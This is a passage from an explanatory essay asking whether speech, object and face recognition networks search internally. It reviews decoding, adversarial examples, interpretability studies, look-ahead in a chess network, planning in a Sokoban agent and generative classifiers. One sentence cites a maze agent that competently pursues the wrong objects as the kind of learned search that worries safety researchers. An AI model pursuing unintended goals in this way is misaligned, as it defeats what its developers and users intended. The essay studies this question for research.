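Many sequences lead to the same transcript, and the transcript's probability is the sum of their probabilities. Training raises this sum for the transcript that a person typed, so nobody has to mark when each letter occurred.

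The simplest way to read out an answer is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable character at each time step but can miss the most probable transcript. Suppose a recording has two time steps, and at each one the letter "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, which gives an empty transcript with probability 0.36. But the transcript "a" has probability 0.64, because it can come from "a a" (0.16), "a –" (0.24) or "– a" (0.24), where "–" is the blank.

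Beam search, the method HARPY used, can avoid this mistake because it keeps several partial transcripts and merges those that become identical. The program can also add a score from a language model, which estimates how likely people are to write a given sequence of words, much as IBM's formula did. *Wav2Vec2.0 on the Edge* (2022) notes that keeping more candidates may improve accuracy but takes memory that small devices don't have.

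Bataev, Andrusenko and colleagues (2025), in *NGPU-LM*, trained a CTC network on about 24,000 hours of English and decoded it in several ways. They tested it on spoken commands and financial speech from outside its training data. The table gives word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. Speed is the number of hours of financial speech transcribed per hour of computing.

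| Decoding method | Errors, commands | Errors, financial speech | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 24.88% | 6.75% | 3,311 |
| Greedy with language model | 22.66% | 6.34% | 3,108 |
| Beam search | 24.88% | 6.75% | 1,905 |
| Beam search with language model | 20.32% | 4.42% | 1,294 |

Beam search alone made no difference to the error rates. With a language model, it helped a great deal, cutting errors on financial speech by about a third compared with greedy decoding. The language model was much less useful without beam search. As with Hearsay-II, knowledge of likely wording can help only if the right word is still among the options.

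Some of this gain comes from new information in the language models, not from searching. Bataev and colleagues built each model from text in the same field as its test, so the financial model already contained a lot of financial vocabulary.

Beam search with a language model helps a speech recognition network most when the network has learned from few transcripts. Baevski and colleagues first trained their largest network on some 53,000 hours of audio without transcripts. After further training on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks, it had an error rate of 2.2 percent on clear recordings, and beam search with a language model reduced this to 1.8 percent. For the same kind of network after further training on only ten minutes of transcribed audio, the search reduced the error rate from 40.2 percent to 4.8 percent.

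Other speech systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, produce their transcripts one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) gives Whisper's average error rate on long recordings as 11.0 percent with greedy decoding and 10.6 percent with beam search. Beam search lowered the error rate on five of the seven test sets and raised it slightly on the other two.

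The most accurate systems today are of this sequential kind. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems as of 27 March 2026, using short English recordings, including meetings, audiobooks, financial calls and European Parliament speeches. The most accurate, Cohere Labs Transcribe, had an average error rate of 5.42 percent. The most accurate CTC system came 34th with 7.40 percent but was about five times as fast. On longer recordings, the most accurate system of any kind had an error rate of 7.32 percent.

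These figures are hard to compare with HARPY's because they measure the share of words that were wrong, while HARPY's 5 percent is the share of sentences it misinterpreted. If each word had an independent 5.42 percent chance of being wrong, about 43 percent of ten-word sentences would contain an error. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, and many would not change a sentence's meaning. But HARPY's users had to keep to its small vocabulary and grammar, while speakers in the newer tests could say whatever they liked.

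CTC with greedy decoding is therefore the clearest speech example against the inference. It is less accurate than the best systems, but it needs only one forward pass and a simple rule for reading out the result. Sequential systems run part of the network repeatedly, so they fit the description "one fixed sequence of operations" less well, even when they never compare alternative transcripts.

### Objects

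The 2012 ImageNet competition was the turning point for object recognition. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet, a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. It had only eight layers with weights, but it learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

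Three years later, ResNet, from Microsoft Research, reduced the error rate to 3.57 percent with networks of up to 152 layers. Very deep networks had been difficult to train. In ResNet, each block of layers computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its input x, so the output is x + F(x). When no correction is needed, F(x) can be close to zero, which leaves the input almost unchanged. The winning entries of both years averaged the outputs of several networks, which takes several times the computation of one network but still a fixed amount per image.

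People often compare ResNet's score with a human error rate of about 5 percent, but that figure came mainly from one researcher who had practised on the categories. Some of the errors came from confusing dog breeds that most people could not name. By 2022, Google's CoCa could classify 91 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess, and errors in the labels had begun to make higher scores less meaningful.

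### Where recognition still fails

A high test score shows that a network does well on photographs like those in the test, but not how well it does on others. Some of its failures look very strange to people.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. They changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Such images are called adversarial examples. Their method calculates the slope of the error with respect to each pixel value, then moves every value a tiny step in the direction that increases the error:

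x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L).

Here ∇L is the list of slopes and ε is the size of the step. Each change is tiny, but a photograph of 220 by 220 pixels has 145,200 colour values. If a score were a simple weighted sum with an average weight of 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 could shift the score by about 10. After softmax, that shift would change the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

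Developers can make networks more resistant to adversarial examples by including them in training, though this usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs somewhat. The problem has shrunk, but in 2024 networks with the best published defences for ImageNet still misclassified nearly two in five photographs when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

Networks can also rely on features that correlate with the right answer but don't determine it, which researchers call shortcut learning. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96 percent of the time. For a standard ResNet, the figure was about 22 percent. Training on images with randomised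 textures raised it to about 81 percent, and a very large network that Google researchers published in 2023 reached 87 percent. The preference for texture came partly from the training data, which networks could mostly classify without using shape.

Networks can lose accuracy even on ordinary photographs if the photographs come from a new source. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and the accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. More varied training data can help a lot. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions, matched an older ResNet's accuracy of 76.2 percent on the original ImageNet test. But on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72.3 percent and the ResNet 32.6 percent.

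Speech follows a similar pattern. Bataev and colleagues trained a CTC network on 24,000 hours of varied speech, and it got 24.88 percent of the words wrong on spoken commands. The same design trained on 960 hours of audiobooks got 51.06 percent wrong. On financial speech, the error rates were 6.75 and 16.09 percent respectively. All four results used greedy decoding.

Face recognition depends heavily on the quality of the photograph. When Schroff and colleagues shrank their test photographs from 65,536 pixels to 1,600, the share of matching pairs that their network accepted fell from 86.4 to 37.8 percent. Newer systems are much better, but NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, injury and poor images. For at least 5 percent of images, the scores were too weak to tell a true match from a false one without a person's help.

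Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In one of NIST's 2025 examples, searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The gallery had more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the program more chances to make a false match, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

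Such mistakes can do serious harm when people trust the result. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches as of March 2026. One of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, but surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not.

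### How good the networks have to be

The inference from hard tasks to search applies to networks that do a task well, even if they make mistakes that a careful person would avoid, as networks still do with faces, speech and objects. Doing well has to mean more than making lucky guesses or passing tests that simple rules could pass. A reasonable minimum is that a network recognises new examples far more reliably than the hand-written programs did, without their restrictions on speakers, scenes and poses.

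FaceNet met this standard for faces in 2015, and ResNet met it for objects the same year. For speech, a CTC network with greedy decoding meets it if trained on enough data. An error rate of 6.75 percent on financial speech from an unfamiliar source is low enough, even though an outside search can reduce it to 4.42 percent. The network with ten minutes of transcripts would not meet the standard, because it did well only with the search.

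A defender of the inference could set a stricter standard for doing well, such as requiring networks to withstand adversarial examples. This would protect the inference from the counterexample, but no published recognition network would meet the standard, so the inference would not apply to any of them. Someone who wants to apply the inference to today's systems also can't hold perception to a standard that those systems would fail on their own tasks.

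The evidence on texture supports a better objection, which is partly true. The networks may be doing an easier task than the one people find hard to specify, with the same answers on most photographs. A network's accuracy on familiar photographs therefore does not show that it recognises shapes as people do. But the easier task is also hard to specify. Nobody has written rules that sort a thousand kinds of object by texture with anything like ResNet's accuracy, so a network that does this in one pass is still a counterexample to the inference if the pass contains no search.

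## Whether recognition networks search internally

The forward pass of a recognition network could still contain a search. If it does, the third premise is false and perception is not a counterexample.

### Picking the highest score

An object classifier's last step is to pick the category with the highest score, an operation called the argmax. A critic might say that this already fits the definition of search, since the 1,000 categories are the candidates, the network scores each one, and the program chooses by score.

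This objection makes search too common to be interesting. If the argmax counts as search, every classifier that uses it searches, however easy its task is to specify. Even a network that sorts whole numbers into odd and even would search, because it calculates two scores and takes the higher one. The universal version of the inference would be true of these classifiers whether or not their tasks were hard to specify. The cautious version would be false of them, because a classifier whose task is easy to specify would be just as likely to search as one whose task is hard to specify.

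The argmax is also a tiny part of recognition. FaceNet has no argmax and returns 128 numbers. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of ResNet, the final layer scores each of 1,000 categories by combining 2,048 numbers with that category's weights, which takes about 2 million multiplications in total. The whole network performs around 4 billion, so more than 99.9 percent of the work comes before it scores any category.

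A useful definition of search therefore has to exclude taking the largest of several numbers that one calculation produces together. Otherwise max pooling would count as search, and so would attention, which rates the relevance of every patch in the image. But the definition still has to include HARPY, whose score for the beginning of a sentence determined which continuations it examined next, and chess programs, which work out what could follow from a move before rating it. The boundary isn't sharp, since even a category score takes a little work, but that work doesn't explore what would follow if the category were right or determine what the network examines next.

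This fuller kind of search is also the kind that worries AI safety researchers. A maze agent that runs competently to the wrong objects needs a way to find routes that works for more than one goal, and taking the largest of 1,000 numbers does not provide one.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, so it cannot keep searching until it finds a good enough answer, as a chess program can. It could still run a short search or examine many candidates at the same time.

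Suppose a network receives a map of a maze as a grid of open squares and walls. The first layer marks the exit. Each later layer marks every open square next to one that the previous layer marked, which a 3×3 filter can do if its corner weights are zero and another input keeps the walls unmarked. After 20 of these later layers, the network has marked every open square within 20 steps of the exit. The layer that first marks a square gives its distance from the exit, so an agent can follow a shortest route by always stepping to a square with a smaller distance. The layers carry out breadth-first search, a standard route-finding method, without a loop.

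Examining candidates in parallel can require a very large network. A maze with 20 junctions and two ways to go at each could have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes, and a network that checked every route separately would need a part for each. Marking squares avoids this because routes that reach the same square share the rest of the calculation.

A feedforward design therefore rules out long searches but not short ones. Whether a particular network runs a short search depends on its weights.

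### Adding up evidence from small patches

The design of some recognition networks makes their decisions unusually easy to trace. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified ResNet-50 so that it processes a photograph only in small overlapping patches. The network scores each patch separately for evidence of each of the 1,000 categories, then averages these scores over all the patches and applies softmax. They called this network a BagNet, after older methods that treated an image as an unordered bag of features.

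For example, suppose a photograph has three patches, which score 6, 1 and 2 for "dog" and 2, 1 and 3 for "cat". The averages are 3 for dog and 2 for cat, so the network answers "dog". Rearranging the patches would change nothing, and each patch makes the same contribution whatever the others show. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

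This crude method works well. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, taken from photographs of 224 by 224, the BagNet had the correct category among its top five predictions 87.6 percent of the time. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did so 80.5 percent of the time, about as often as a single AlexNet. The best bag-of-features methods before deep learning reached 75 percent.

The highest-scoring patches help explain this success. The network often identified a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. It recognised book jackets mainly by their text, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites that had writing on them.

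A BagNet cannot compare rival interpretations of a whole photograph, because it combines information from distant patches only by averaging. It could conceivably run a small search inside a patch, since each patch goes through many layers, but that search would have access to very little of the picture. A single exception would refute the universal version of the inference, and a BagNet is a better candidate than a more accurate network whose workings are harder to trace. It also meets the minimum standard for doing well, since it sorts unrestricted photographs into 1,000 categories, which no hand-written program came close to doing.

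Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge compared a BagNet with VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, and found a correlation of 0.88 between their category scores. They also scrambled photographs in a way that roughly preserves local textures but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise.

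In another test, they covered parts of a photograph one at a time and then all together. If a network adds up evidence from each part separately, the separate effects should sum to the joint effect. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, including ResNets. These networks combine distant parts of a picture in ways that a BagNet cannot, so the evidence from BagNets applies to them less directly. They could do this without searching, since a fixed set of weights can respond to a wheel and a frame together.

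### Removing layers from a trained network

Researchers can also learn about a network's algorithm by damaging the network. If a program works through a long chain of steps, where each step depends on the result of the one before, deleting a step should ruin the answer.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted parts of networks trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. One was a ResNet with 110 layers in 54 blocks. They deleted a block by leaving out its correction F(x) and passing its input x on unchanged. Deleting any single block had no noticeable effect, except for a modest one at the few blocks that shrink the image. They also tested a 15-layer VGG network, which has no such bypass, and deleting any one of its layers reduced accuracy to chance.

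Deleting more blocks increased the error gradually. Removing 10 of the ResNet's 54 blocks raised its error rate from about 6 percent to around 20 percent, and removing 20 severely reduced performance. Swapping blocks also increased the error smoothly, even though it put some later operations before earlier ones.

Veit and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a collection of paths. Information can go through a block or around it, so three blocks give 2³, or 8, paths from input to output, and 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴. Deleting 10 blocks still leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the total. Training also seems to rely on short paths. Almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, and a network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time had an error rate of 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for normal training.

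These results are evidence against a long search in which every step is essential, but weaker evidence against other kinds of search. A search that examined candidates in parallel, or one that made many small improvements to the same answer, might survive the loss of a block. VGG's collapse when a layer is deleted is not evidence of search, because the deletion gives every later layer inputs unlike any it received in training.

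### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Researchers have also worked out what some parts of recognition networks compute. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, an object classifier from Google, and the weights that connect them. (A neuron here is one of the network's learned filters together with its output.) They use "circuit" to mean a group of connected neurons that performs a recognisable job.

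Olah and colleagues' most detailed example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. These neurons get most of their input from earlier neurons that respond to lines and simpler curves. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, the strong positive weights lay along a curve. The later neuron therefore responds when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve in those places.

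Several kinds of evidence supported this account. Photographs that strongly activated a curve neuron reliably contained curves at the expected angle, and so did artificial images that the researchers optimised to activate it. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron's response weakened and the neuron for the next orientation responded more strongly.

The most demanding test was rebuilding the circuit, which has around 50,000 weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using the principles they had found instead of copying the original numbers. The hand-built neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of sizes and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well.

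The curve circuit does not search in any useful sense. Its neurons compute weighted sums for all orientations at once, and none of them computes the consequences of a possible answer. The researchers found similar arrangements deeper in the network, where neurons that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues feed into a dog head detector, and neurons that detect wheels and windows feed into a car detector.

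But the circuits that researchers have explained make up a small part of the network. Even for the curve neurons, many of the smaller weights have no known purpose. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If one neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, there are 25 possible relationships between them and only one weight. A search could be hard to recognise in a part of the network where most neurons are like this.

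### How researchers found look-ahead in a chess network

Failing to find search in a network is little evidence of its absence if the available methods could not have detected it. Researchers have found something close to search inside a chess-playing network, so the methods can detect it in at least one case.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that combines the network with a hand-written tree search. They removed the search. The network alone, which has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single forward pass, still plays very strongly, with a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

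They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for them. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should represent that later move while it chooses the first one.

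Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can test squares individually. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both positions, then ran it on the original again with the numbers for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. This technique, activation patching, shows how much the original numbers mattered to the answer.

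The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers compared this with the effect of patching other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, whose importance was unsurprising. The most important remaining square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to about 37 percent.

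They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried this information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that head's connection between the two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to predict the third move's landing square. It was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 percent of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe's own training can't explain all of its accuracy.

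A search has to compare alternatives, so looking ahead along one sequence of moves is not enough. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025) extends their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports evidence that the network considers several sequences and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

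A network can also contain look-ahead that does not decide its answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles that Leela had "forgotten", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The subtitle attributes the problem to learned priors (expectations from training) that override look-ahead. Poor answers are therefore not good evidence that a network lacks look-ahead.

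### Plans in a box-pushing game

The evidence of internal planning is more complete for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned to play from experience, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. The network is recurrent, with three layers that it runs three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to read, for every square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction.

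When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive runs of the layers, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When they made the player wait five moves at the start, the network got 15 extra runs and its plans became more accurate.

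They then changed the plans directly, in 200 levels they built so that the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. They altered the network's internal numbers so that the short route's squares were marked "never" and the first square of the long route pointed along that route. With this change in the last layer, the player took the long route and solved the level 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for changes of similar size in random directions. In 200 levels with a short and a long route for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

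This is close to the full definition of search, because the network forms possible plans, drops some that won't work, and acts on the one that remains. The evidence that it drops plans is the weakest, since it consists mainly of examples in which the network appears to evaluate a plan and change it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes part of the mechanism in a similar network, where some channels extend the paths of the boxes, others copy these paths to work out where the player has to stand, and others select the next move.

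Feedforward networks can do some of this too. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a probe predicted future box movements from a ResNet's activations about as well as from those of a recurrent network. The ResNet probe scored 84.5 percent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The ResNet's plan improved from the early to the middle layers, though the network was worse than the recurrent one at constructing correct plans and did worse on harder levels. The ResNet design, which Microsoft's object classifier shares, therefore does not prevent a network from building a plan in one pass.

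Some of the clearest evidence of learned look-ahead comes from easily specified tasks such as chess and Sokoban. This counts somewhat against the expectation that search occurs mainly in tasks that are hard to specify.

### Comparable tests on recognition networks

Most recent studies of recognition networks have not tested whether the networks search internally. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding a sparse set of connections responsible for recognising a given category. Switching off such a circuit can correct a mistake or remove an unwanted behaviour. The method also finds the circuits behind typographic attacks, in which a written word changes the answer, as when CLIP identifies an apple as an iPod because a note on it reads "iPod". One would expect a collection of learned detectors to have separate circuits for separate categories. But the method finds connections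 that affect an answer without checking whether the network compares possible answers, so it does not test for search.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes this kind of research on vision transformers, a type of attention-based image network, as still emerging. Part of the reason is that vision is harder to study than language. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that many visual features are difficult to describe in words and that an image is split into far more patches than a typical language experiment has words. A network may also process two pictures of the same category through different pathways, so averaging over the pictures can obscure both pathways.

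Search is also hard to test for in recognition networks because recognition has no agreed intermediate steps. Jenner and colleagues, by contrast, knew the third move from the puzzle's solution, so they knew what to look for inside Leela. If a probe found evidence for "wolf" in the middle layers of a network that finally answered "husky", that would not show that the network had considered a wolf and rejected it, since even a BagNet calculates a wolf score for every patch.

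A more informative test could use pictures with two plausible readings, such as an animal half hidden behind a fence. If the network searches, it should represent what each reading implies about the rest of the picture, such as where a dog's other ear would have to be. Researchers could alter that representation to conflict with the picture and see whether the network switched to the other reading. A network that only adds up evidence would not represent these implications, so researchers would have nothing to alter.

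Without a good test of this kind, we can't rule out that a network contains a short search nobody has noticed. The evidence from BagNets, layer deletion and curve circuits is also limited to photographs of objects. It is reasonable to extend these findings to faces, because FaceNet uses similar convolutional layers, but extending them to speech is more of a guess.

### Layers as steps of refinement

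On another reading of the same evidence, a recognition network improves its answer step by step and so does something like optimisation. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose that several successive layers work on the same features, each refining the estimates of the one before. One layer might roughly estimate where an animal's ear is, and the next few might correct it. Greff et al. argue that the usual description of deep networks, in which each layer computes more abstract features than the last, from edges to eyes to faces, is incomplete.

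This explains the results of layer deletion very well. If 54 blocks each make a small correction, leaving one out should do little harm, and changing their order should do a moderate amount. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) takes its title from the same idea, and a short calculation shows how it relates to gradient descent. Let L(x) be the error the network would make if the rest of it received x. When a block adds a small correction F(x), the error becomes approximately

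L(x + F(x)) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · F(x).

If the correction reduces the error, the last term must be negative, so the block has moved x at least partly down the slope of the error, as a step of gradient descent would. A ResNet with 50 useful blocks therefore looks like 50 steps of descent.

But this error depends on the correct label, which is available during training and not when the network recognises a new photograph, so the network cannot be measuring the error or its slope at that point. It applies corrections that helped on earlier photographs during training. Similarly, a cook can follow a recipe without tasting anything, even though each step brings the dish closer to being ready.

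A defender of this reading needs an objective that the network could use without knowing the label. CRATE, a transformer introduced in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), was designed around an objective that rewards compact and sparse descriptions of an image, where "sparse" means that most of the numbers are zero. Its designers derived steps towards that objective and used them as the network's layers.

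One part of each layer uses ISTA, a standard algorithm for sparse descriptions. Suppose y is a list of numbers describing a patch, and the columns of a table D are learned building blocks. ISTA looks for amounts z, none of them negative, that rebuild y from few blocks. It tries to minimise

J(z) = ½‖y − Dz‖² + λ Σ z,

where the first term measures how badly the blocks rebuild y, and the second penalises using a lot of them. One update is

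z′ = max(0, z + η Dᵀ(y − Dz) − ηλ).

The difference y − Dz is the part of y that the current description misses. Multiplying it by Dᵀ shows which blocks would help reduce that difference, and η is the size of the step. Subtracting ηλ lowers every amount a little, and the maximum replaces negative amounts with zero.

For example, suppose the two blocks are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and y is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the second block. CRATE starts from z = y. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, one step reduces the first amount from 0.6 to 0.31 and the second from 0.8 to 0.67. The objective J falls from 0.268 to 0.139, and the second block, which matches y, now makes up a larger share of the description.

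Measurements suggest that CRATE's layers work as intended. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that compression and sparsity both improve consistently from layer to layer. The network also performs well on ImageNet, though its designers did not try to match the best transformers.

CRATE is therefore a recognition network that works by optimisation, which makes it an example of internal search if gradient descent counts as search. But people chose the objective and designed the steps, so the optimisation is no more learned than HARPY's beam search. Each layer also has its own learned building blocks, so successive steps do not optimise exactly the same objective. To show that ordinary recognition networks learn to optimise, someone would have to find an objective inside one of them and demonstrate that its layers respond to it. Showing that error falls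 from layer to layer isn't enough, because any sequence of useful steps would produce that.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The difference between CRATE and an ordinary classifier resembles the distinction in statistics between direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation looks for the best answer to each new problem separately. Amortised optimisation learns from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to an answer, which spreads the computation needed to find answers over all later uses.

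A satnav optimises directly when it compares routes to an address. Someone who has driven to the same office for ten years turns left at the bakery out of habit, without comparing routes. Habit is quicker, but if the road is closed, it doesn't give the driver another route, while the satnav can find one by the same procedure as before.

In symbols, a direct optimiser receives an input x and calculates

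θ* = argmin J(θ; x),

where the minimum is over possible answers θ. An amortised system instead has a function f with adjustable weights φ. Training chooses the weights that make f(x; φ) match the known answers as closely as possible, on average over many examples. For a new input, the system calculates f(x; φ) once and minimises nothing.

Ordinary recognition networks fit the second description, because gradient descent does the optimising before anyone uses them. Their failures fit it too. A direct optimiser with a good objective should cope with unfamiliar inputs and benefit from extra time, as the Sokoban network did when its player waited. Standard classifiers gain nothing from extra time, and Recht and colleagues found that they lose accuracy even on new photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals.

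But a network that learned in an amortised way can still contain a search, because "amortised" describes how its weights were learned and leaves open what they compute. Leela comes close. According to Jenner and colleagues, the version they studied learned from the results of tree searches run by an earlier model. This is a very pure form of amortised training, since the network learned to go straight from a position to the answer a search would have given, yet it still ended up looking ahead.

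Whether training produces search may depend on how well simpler methods work. Researchers found look-ahead in Leela on chess puzzles that a weaker network could not solve. Object recognition puts less pressure on a network to develop anything similar, because a simpler method already works well. A BagNet averages evidence from patches 33 pixels wide, and its five best guesses include the right category for seven in every eight photographs.

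## Perceptual tasks where search or repeated processing helps

Most recognition networks seem to work without search, but a program can also recognise an image by searching. It generates pictures of what the image might show and finds the one that fits best, a method called analysis by synthesis. The speech recogniser HARPY did something similar when it compared a recording with the sounds of permitted sentences.

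*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued more than 150 years ago that the brain may need to infer the causes of its sensory signals. This inference requires a generative model, which can produce examples of what it has learned about. Until recently, generative models could not handle difficult photographs, so nobody could compare this approach fairly with ordinary networks.

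### Recognising digits by drawing them

Schott, Rauber and colleagues built such a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). They trained ten generative models, one per digit. Each has a generator G that turns a list of eight numbers, the latent variable z, into a picture of its digit. Changing z changes how the digit is drawn, perhaps its slant or the thickness of its strokes.

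To classify an image x, the program finds the best z for each digit y and calculates the score

ℓ(y) = max [log p(x | z, y) − D(z)],

where the maximum is over z. The first term measures how well the generated picture matches the image. The second, D(z), is a penalty for latent values that would be unusual for that digit. The score approximates a lower bound on the log probability that the model for digit y would produce the image, and the program picks the digit with the highest score.

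Schott and colleagues used normal distributions for both terms. Apart from constants, maximising the score is then the same as minimising

J(z) = ‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² + ½‖z‖²,

where σ sets how much mismatch the model tolerates.

For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness 1 and 0.6, and z is a single number. The generator for sevens produces (1, z), the generator for ones produces (z, 0), and 2σ² is 1. For sevens, J(z) is (z − 0.6)² + ½z². Gradient descent from z = 0 with a step size of 0.25 moves z to 0.3, then 0.375, and approaches 0.4, where J is 0.12. The lowest J for ones is about 0.69, so the program classifies the image as a seven.

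Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor value of z, so the real program tries 8,000 random values for each digit, then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one. For ten digits, this makes 80,000 candidate pictures and 500 gradient steps per image, while an ordinary network needs one forward pass. A program could generate the candidates once and reuse them, but it would have to repeat the gradient steps for every image.

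Each generative model also had an encoder, a network that estimates z in a single pass, which is a form of amortised inference. Schott and colleagues used the encoders only during training, because an attacker could fool them like any other network.

The slow method did not make the classifier more accurate on ordinary digits, but it made many attacks much harder. The table gives the percentage of digits each system still classified correctly after the best attack Schott and colleagues could find. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The adversarially trained network, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, was the best earlier defence. The black-and-white version of the search classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

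| System | No attack | Total change up to 1.5 | Each pixel up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Search classifier | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Search classifier, black and white | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The search classifier did badly when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, but it was the only system that resisted most attacks of each of the other two kinds. The altered digits that fooled it often looked ambiguous to people too, such as by looking halfway between two digits.

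This resistance comes partly from how the program scores a digit. The score depends on the distance between the image and the closest picture the program can generate, and a small change to the image can change that distance only slightly. Schott and colleagues used this to prove that an attacker needs a total change of at least 0.69 on average, assuming that the program finds the best z.

Claims of robustness often turn out to be wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes several defences that only hid the gradients attackers use to find harmful changes to an input. Other researchers soon defeated these defences. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the structure of their classifier blocks the usual calculation of gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage, so they also tested it with attacks that don't need gradients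 and one designed for their system.

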